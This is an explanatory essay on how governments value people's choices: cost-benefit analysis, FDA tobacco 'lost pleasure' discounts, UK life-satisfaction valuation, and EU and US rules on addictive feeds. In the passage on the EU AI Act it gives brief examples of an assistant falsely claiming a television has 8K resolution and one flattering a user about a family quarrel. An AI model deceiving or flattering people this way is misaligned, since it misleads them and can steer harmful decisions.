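A user who could read an assistant's cards could challenge the values behind its answers. Few people see the measures of value that governments use when deciding which rules on cigarettes, cars or clean water go ahead. Governments have also begun to police the measures that companies maximise, such as the time people spend watching videos. In both roles, officials must decide when to treat people's choices as reliable evidence of what they value.

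### Adding up what people would pay

In a *cost-benefit analysis*, officials compare estimates of what the people who gain from a policy would pay for it with what the people who lose would accept as compensation. Suppose a new road would save time for 10 wealthy commuters, who would pay $500 each, and bring noise to 100 poorer residents, who would accept $40 each. The gains come to $5,000 and the losses to $4,000, so the road passes the test.

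The usual justification is that the commuters could compensate the residents and still come out ahead. But they seldom pay, and *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Redistribution* (Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, 2013) objects that hypothetical compensation has little ethical relevance. The residents may also have asked for only $40 because they need the money more than the commuters do.

Fleurbaey and Schokkaert prefer to compare people by *equivalent income*, the income that, with perfect health, would be as good for a person as her actual income and health. Suppose two people each live on $40,000 and have the same bad back. One would give up $10,000 a year to be healthy and the other $2,000, so their equivalent incomes are $30,000 and $38,000, and the first counts as worse off. The method can still rank people when their answers are somewhat inconsistent. If the first person would give up anything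 from $8,000 to $12,000 depending on how she is asked, her equivalent income is between $28,000 and $32,000, still below the other person's $38,000.

American agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House budget office. A 2023 revision let them give extra weight to gains for poorer people. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which relies mainly on unweighted willingness to pay.

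Regulators can use an accurate figure that measures the wrong thing. American students wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. An agency that used the first figure to value a campus-wide shutdown would record a loss where the students expected a gain.

### A charge for the harm people ignore

The totals also change if some choices are mistakes. The woman with the phone gains 6 units of utility from scrolling on Tuesday night and loses 10 on Wednesday. Because of her present bias, she counts only half the loss, so scrolling seems to her to be worth 1 unit. Over a million such evenings, an economist who trusts Tuesday's choices would record a gain of 1 million units, and one who uses the long-run criterion would record a loss of 4 million.

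Economists who take the second view often recommend a tax equal to the harm a person ignores. Here that is

(1 − 0.5) × 10 = 5.

With a charge of 5, scrolling is worth 1 − 5 = −4 to her on Tuesday, the same as its long-run value, so she goes to bed. Unlike a ban, the charge lets her scroll when she has good reason to. If scrolling would give her 12 because a friend has just posted wedding photos, it is worth 12 − 5 − 5 = 2, so she pays the charge and looks at them.

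Other people would have to pay the charge too. Suppose a second woman has no present bias, also gains 6 from scrolling, and loses only 4 the next day. Scrolling leaves her better off by 2, but a charge of 5 would stop her. A charge of 1.5 would stop only the first woman, and the government could return the revenue. So if officials can't tell the two apart, a charge well below the harm the first woman ignores can do better than one that matches it.

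In 2001 Gruber and Kőszegi estimated that even modest present bias would justify a cigarette tax of at least $1 a pack to account for the harm smokers do to themselves. But they assumed that the preference a person holds in advance is the right one. Dinner with her old friend was assigned the same numbers as scrolling, so a charge of 5 on restaurants would have kept her at home.

### The price of lost pleasure

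The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to quantify such mistakes when it regulated tobacco. In 2011 it required graphic warnings on cigarette packets, a rule that a federal appeals court struck down the next year on free-speech grounds. In its analysis of the rule, the agency estimated the health benefits to people who would quit, then subtracted the enjoyment they would lose.

Accounts differ on how much of smokers' health benefits the FDA subtracted. A research grant summary on Grantome gives 76% to 93%. *FDA Is Imposing Moral Preferences Under the Guise of Science*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, gives 10% to 93%. *Top Economists Tell FDA Its…*, a statement from the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, gives more than 50%. The figure is clearer for the FDA's 2014 proposal to regulate e-cigarettes, cigars and other tobacco products, which kept 30% of the estimated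 benefit as a "welfare gain ratio". A comment from UCSF pointed out that this amounts to a 70% discount.

The FDA reasoned that smokers know about and act on some of the risks but not all. An invented example shows how this can lead to a large discount on the health benefit. Suppose a pack costs $8 and does $10 of harm to the smoker's health. If she takes account of only $4 of the harm, she buys every pack that is worth more than $12 to her. If a warning made her take account of the full harm, she would give up the packs worth between $12 and $18. If their values are spread evenly, she loses $15 of enjoyment on the average pack and saves the $8 price, a net loss of $7. That offsets 70% of the $10 health benefit.

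| Harm she already takes into account | Average enjoyment of packs she gives up | Enjoyment lost, less the price | Share of health benefit offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $13 | $5 | 50% |
| $4 | $15 | $7 | 70% |
| $9 | $17.50 | $9.50 | 95% |

The offset is different for a weak warning. If the warning led a smoker who had ignored all the harm to notice $2 of it, she would give up only the packs worth between $8 and $10 to her, and the offset would be 10%.

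The estimate also assumes that what she would pay for a pack measures enjoyment. But an addicted smoker also gets relief from a craving that earlier cigarettes caused. Suppose this relief accounts for $7 of the $15, and she won't need it once she has quit. She then loses $8 of enjoyment and saves $8, so the offset is zero. Her purchases would be the same whether the $7 reflected relief or enjoyment.

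An agency could instead treat some of the smoking as mistakes whose pleasure doesn't count, and the rest as informed purchases by people for whom smoking is only just worth it. Those people gain nothing by quitting, because the enjoyment they lose cancels the whole health benefit. The discount then equals the share of smoking that the agency doesn't treat as a mistake. If it treats 30% of the smoking as a mistake, the discount is 70%, and if it treats 90% as a mistake, the discount is 10%.

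Most of the economists who commented publicly thought the FDA had treated far too little smoking as a mistake. UCSF's *FDA Dramatically Underestimated the Net Benefits of Graphic Warning Labels* (2014) announced a paper in which Frank Chaloupka and other leading economists argued that standard models fit cigarette smoking badly. *Wide range of economists criticise FDA application of a consumer surplus discount* (Glantz 2014) reports that none of the outside economists Reuters contacted supported the FDA's discount for lost consumer surplus, and that the critics included Gruber, whose work the FDA had cited. Inside government, however, some economists wanted larger discounts. According to a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News, a paper by two FDA economists and a colleague at the budget office argued for discounts of up to 99% on the benefits of regulations that reduce guilty pleasures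 such as junk food and alcohol.

Some of the criticism was weaker than the argument from addiction. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids thought it absurd that a more effective policy should be counted as causing a larger loss of pleasure. But a more effective policy also has larger health benefits, and any rule that leads people to give up something they enjoy causes more lost pleasure the better it works. HuffPost's *For Policy Discouraging Smoking, FDA Defies Common Sense in Weighing 'Lost Pleasure'* reports the economists' argument that the lost satisfaction is not a cost to smokers who quit because of a warning, since they judge themselves better off. Their choice shows only that they gain more than they lose, so they may still lose something. The smoker who gave up packs worth $15 was better off by $3 a pack, not by $10.

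Reason Foundation's *Consumer Surplus in the FDA's Tobacco Regulations* argues that agencies should count adult smokers' full consumer surplus, and that behavioural economists have given no convincing reason to reduce it. According to an earlier article from the think tank, in 2016 the FDA stopped explicitly subtracting smokers' lost pleasure from the estimated benefits of its rules. But an agency that subtracts nothing in effect assumes that all the smoking it prevents was a mistake.

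### Putting a price on life satisfaction

Under guidance the UK Treasury issued in 2021, officials can put a monetary value on changes in *life satisfaction*, which lets them avoid sorting choices into good and bad ones. Surveys measure life satisfaction by asking people to rate how satisfied they are with their lives from 0 to 10. The guidance values one extra point for one person for one year at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. Suppose a scheme against loneliness costs £1.1 million and raises 200 people's satisfaction by half a point for a year. The total gain is 100 points, worth £1.3 million at the central value, so the scheme passes. It would fail at the lowest value, which puts the benefit at £1 million.

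Applied to smoking, this approach would count better health and lost pleasure together, as far as people's ratings reflect them. In 2005 Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan used American and Canadian happiness surveys in a similar way and found that people likely to smoke reported being happier when cigarette taxes rose, which is hard to reconcile with the theory of rational addiction.

But satisfaction can conflict with what people want. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert point out that two people may agree that one of them has the better life, even though she is less happy because her ambitions are higher. Satisfaction ratings may also miss benefits that people would pay for. In the 2020 phone experiment, many participants gave up money to keep their limits, but the limits did not clearly change their satisfaction with life. Going by those ratings, a Treasury official would value the limits at about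 nothing. A thin measure and a reflective one can both be right here, since people may care about how they spend an evening without it changing how they judge their whole life.

### European rules on addictive design

Governments have targeted the features that encourage scrolling and, more recently, the signals that feeds rely on, rather than charging people by the hour to scroll.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Articles 34 and 35 apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess *systemic risks*, which include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and take effective steps to reduce them, whether or not their interfaces deceive anyone.

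The European Commission has relied on the rule about risk in its cases on addictive design. In February 2026 it preliminarily found TikTok in breach, partly because infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

In July, the European Commission (2026) made similar findings against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*. It said that Meta had disregarded information about how long minors use the apps at night, and that Meta's time-management tools were easy to dismiss and did not meaningfully reduce use. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented".

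In November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* addressed "rabbit holes", in which a person who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more of them. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* explains the complaint about user control, which is that TikTok has a "not interested" button but its algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to requests to see less of something. The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on explicit preferences and test the algorithm regularly.

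In effect, the Commission is asking TikTok to give less weight to revealed preferences and more to what people say they want. But its complaint is about mental health, and what people say they want can be bad for their mental health. A girl with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more weight-loss videos, and a feed that followed her stated preferences would show them to her. The remedy suits people who watch such videos and wish they didn't. To protect people who do want the videos, the Commission would have to say openly that it is putting their welfare ahead of their stated preferences.

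None of these findings is final. The companies can reply, and if the Commission confirms its views, it can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, a Czech television report, adds that the Commission also issued preliminary findings against TikTok on the protection of minors in July 2026 and on researchers' access to public data in October 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta case contestable and the finding largely strategic and symbolic. This criticism has some merit, because although a recital to the Act mentions designs that may encourage behavioural addiction, the Act sets no threshold for excessive use and gives no test for telling a compulsive user from an enthusiastic one.

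Since February 2025, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause serious harm. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. This resembles Bernheim's definition of a mistake, which also depends on what the person would have chosen without a misunderstanding.

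The ban would be hard to apply to flattery. The assistant that falsely told a shopper a television had 8K resolution deceived her, but an unsuitable television is hardly a significant harm. An assistant that tells a woman she was right to quarrel with her sister may do more harm without saying anything false. To show a breach, a regulator would need evidence that the assistant used a manipulative technique, and that people who talked to it made seriously harmful decisions that similar people who hadn't talked to it did not make.

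The Commission also plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act. It consulted the public in 2025, and its 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of that year. Unlike the duties about systemic risk, consumer law can cover smaller companies, including makers of games and shopping apps. The drafters will have to decide whether an addictive design is unfair because people regret using it, because it harms them, or because it exploits a weakness even when no harm follows. A company could use surveys of its users to answer the claim that they regret using its product, but surveys would be little help against the claim that the design exploits a weakness.

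### Trials, settlements and bans in the United States

American plaintiffs have relied mostly on general laws about negligence and deception. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and failed to warn users of the risks. It awarded $6 million, according to Scientific American. New Mexico also won a trial against Meta.

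A larger case went to trial in August. A coalition of states had sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of designing its apps to be addictive to children and hiding what it knew. Meta denied this. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* describes testimony by a former Facebook engineering director that internal research showed young people having harmful experiences far more often than the company disclosed. The states also confronted the head of Instagram with his public statements promoting the "Take a Break" feature, which 1.8% of teenagers used, according to an internal document.

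To support a claim of deception, the states could compare what Meta said with what it knew, without a theory of what is good for teenagers. The 1.8% figure is much weaker evidence about what teenagers want. They may have been content without breaks, been unaware of the feature, or expected to stop without it. In the 2020 phone experiment, by contrast, most adults used limits after the researchers offered and explained them.

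Meta and the states settled in the second week of the trial. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. They can choose a non-personalised feed, and an independent auditor will have broad access to the company's information. According to MLex (2026), Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and $5 billion more if other large platforms adopt the same changes. The settlement, announced by the California Attorney General, is subject to court approval. DLN News (2026) reports that Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms too lenient.

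If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, the two-hour limit falls to one hour. This condition makes some sense, though it may look like bargaining with children's welfare. If teenagers use these apps partly for fear of missing out, a teenager loses less from a strict limit when her friends have the same one.

Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that Meta still earns its money by selling young people's attention. The criticism is fair but incomplete. A company can respect a two-hour limit and still fill those two hours with whatever is hardest to put down. The non-personalised feed would change that, but only for young people who choose it or whose parents choose it for them.

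California has gone further by regulating the feed itself. Its Senate Bill 976 bars addictive feeds for minors unless a parent consents. Assembly Bill 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, bars them for children under 16 even with a parent's consent. The Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026) reports that both take effect on January 1, 2027. The second law targets "psychologically exploitative features", a phrase quoted in *Google, Meta, TikTok sue to block California youth social media law* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*, a feed counts as addictive if it uses data about a person or their device to choose or rank what other users have posted.

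This definition identifies a practice and doesn't mention addiction, so an inspector can look for the practice without showing that any particular child scrolls compulsively. But unless an exception applied, the definition could also cover a feed that a 15-year-old had built by asking for science videos and no gossip. Researchers have been trying to give people this kind of control.

Google, Meta and TikTok sued on November 4, claiming that the law violates their right to free speech and a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. As of November 6, no court had ruled. TikTok's lawyers describe a mother who has set a 30-minute limit for her 15-year-old and decided that a feed of new musicians and science teachers is good for the child. They say she can no longer choose that feed. This is a good objection to the second law but not to the first, under which the mother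 could consent.

In a statement that Ortutay quotes in *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children*, TikTok also defends "curating content based on user preferences" and compares itself to bookshops. If the Commission is right that TikTok gives viewing time more weight than requests, these are mostly preferences in the thin sense. A bookshop that kept offering a customer the kind of book she had asked not to see would find it harder to claim that it was following her preferences.

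### What would prove a breach

These rules protect different things, so the evidence that would show a breach also differs.

| Rule | What it protects | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| EU rule on deceptive design | Free and informed decisions | Users decide differently when the interface is clear and neutral |
| EU rule on systemic risk | Physical and mental well-being | The company overlooked a serious risk, or its measures don't reduce it |
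| EU ban on manipulative AI | Informed decisions, where serious harm is at stake | A manipulative technique changed decisions and caused or was likely to cause significant harm |
| US consumer protection law | Truthful information | Public statements contradict what the company knew |
| California, with parental consent | The parent's judgement | A minor gets an addictive feed without consent |
| California, under 16 | The legislature's view of what suits children | A child gets a restricted feature |

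The last two rules are the easiest to enforce and take the least account of what a child gets from the feed. The rule on systemic risk is the most ambitious, and enforcing it requires data about harm, which time spent alone does not provide. A person who watches three hours of cookery videos may be learning to cook. To identify harm, an investigator would have to know whether she sleeps less, wishes she had stopped, or keeps failing to follow her own plans.

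An investigator can also prove that a safeguard is ineffective without defining harm. If people dismiss a break reminder with one tap and keep watching as long as before, the reminder doesn't reduce use. The investigator would still need evidence that watching less would be better for people. The Commission says it relied on Meta's internal data and risk reports, scientific research, and interviews with experts, including some in behavioural addiction. Experiments on the platform would be stronger evidence, since people who scroll all night may be unhappy for other reasons.

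### Do officials know better than users?

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman have argued since the 2000s that officials rarely know enough to correct people's mistakes. To set the right charge for the woman with the phone, an official would have to know how much of Wednesday's loss she ignores and what she already does about it. If she leaves her phone in the kitchen most nights, the charge addresses a problem she has already solved, and she may drop her own rule once the charge is in place. The official would also need to know how much she differs from everyone else who pays it.

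A person's errors can also cancel out. Suppose she counts only half of future losses but believes that scrolling will cause her a loss of 20 on Wednesday, when the true loss is 10. Scrolling then seems worth 6 − 0.5 × 20 = −4, so she goes to bed, which is the better choice by the long-run criterion. If an official corrects her belief about the loss, scrolling seems worth 1 again, and she starts to scroll, which leaves her worse off by the official's own standard.

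Rizzo and Whitman add that officials have biases of their own. They may overreact to a shocking story or care more about the next election than about later results, and companies can lobby them. The tobacco dispute gives the critics some support, because the government's position on the discount changed more than smokers did. Government economists defended discounts of 70% in a rule and up to 99% in a paper, and two years later the FDA stopped stating a discount at all.

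This objection is strong against a finely calculated tax but weaker against rules for feeds, because somebody has to decide the order of the videos and the company doesn't know what is good for each user either. The company has far more data than a regulator, but Kleinberg and colleagues showed that records of use can look the same whether users are happier or worse off. The company also profits from users' mistakes. A user can leave a bad app more easily than a bad law, though leaving is harder when all her friends are on the app.

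Officials can report their uncertainty by giving a range instead of one figure, as Bernheim does when a person's choices conflict. Suppose a tobacco rule brings $100 million in health benefits and has other costs of $20 million. If officials discount the health benefits by 10% for lost pleasure, the rule has a net benefit of $70 million, but with a 93% discount it has a net loss of $13 million. It breaks even at 80%. If an agency published this range, its critics could focus on whether lost pleasure could plausibly cancel more than four-fifths of the health benefits, though they might still disagree about the answer.

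Ignorance is also a reason to prefer rules that people can get out of. An adult who wants to scroll at night should be able to turn off a default lock, and Sugden's opportunity criterion supports this. But a lock she can dismiss at midnight hardly restrains her then, which is the Commission's complaint about Meta's tools. Delaying the change would help. In the 2020 phone experiment, changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people could have as much time as they wanted if they decided the day before. A delay favors the calmer choice while requiring only one day's notice from someone who disagrees, though it would not have helped the woman whose friend was in town for one night.

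The case for firmer rules is stronger for children, since few people think something is good for a 12-year-old just because she chooses it. That doesn't mean the state should choose instead of a parent. The Commission objects that parental controls take time and technical skill. This objection supports strict defaults that parents can lift, as in Meta's settlement, more than a ban that they can't lift.

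Finally, regulators can require companies to find out. The Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest platforms, and Meta's settlement provides for an auditor. The researchers or the auditor could ask for more than hours and clicks. An auditor could have the company give a random sample of adults a feed that ignores viewing time, leave a similar group with the usual feed, and ask both groups a month later how they slept, what they regretted watching and which feed they wanted to keep. The auditor should choose the sample and keep it secret, or the company could learn to please the people surveyed. If the groups gave much the same answers, the Commission would have little reason to insist that feeds ignore viewing time. If most people given the new feed wanted to keep it, TikTok could no longer cite the hours they used to spend on the old one as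 proof of what they prefer.
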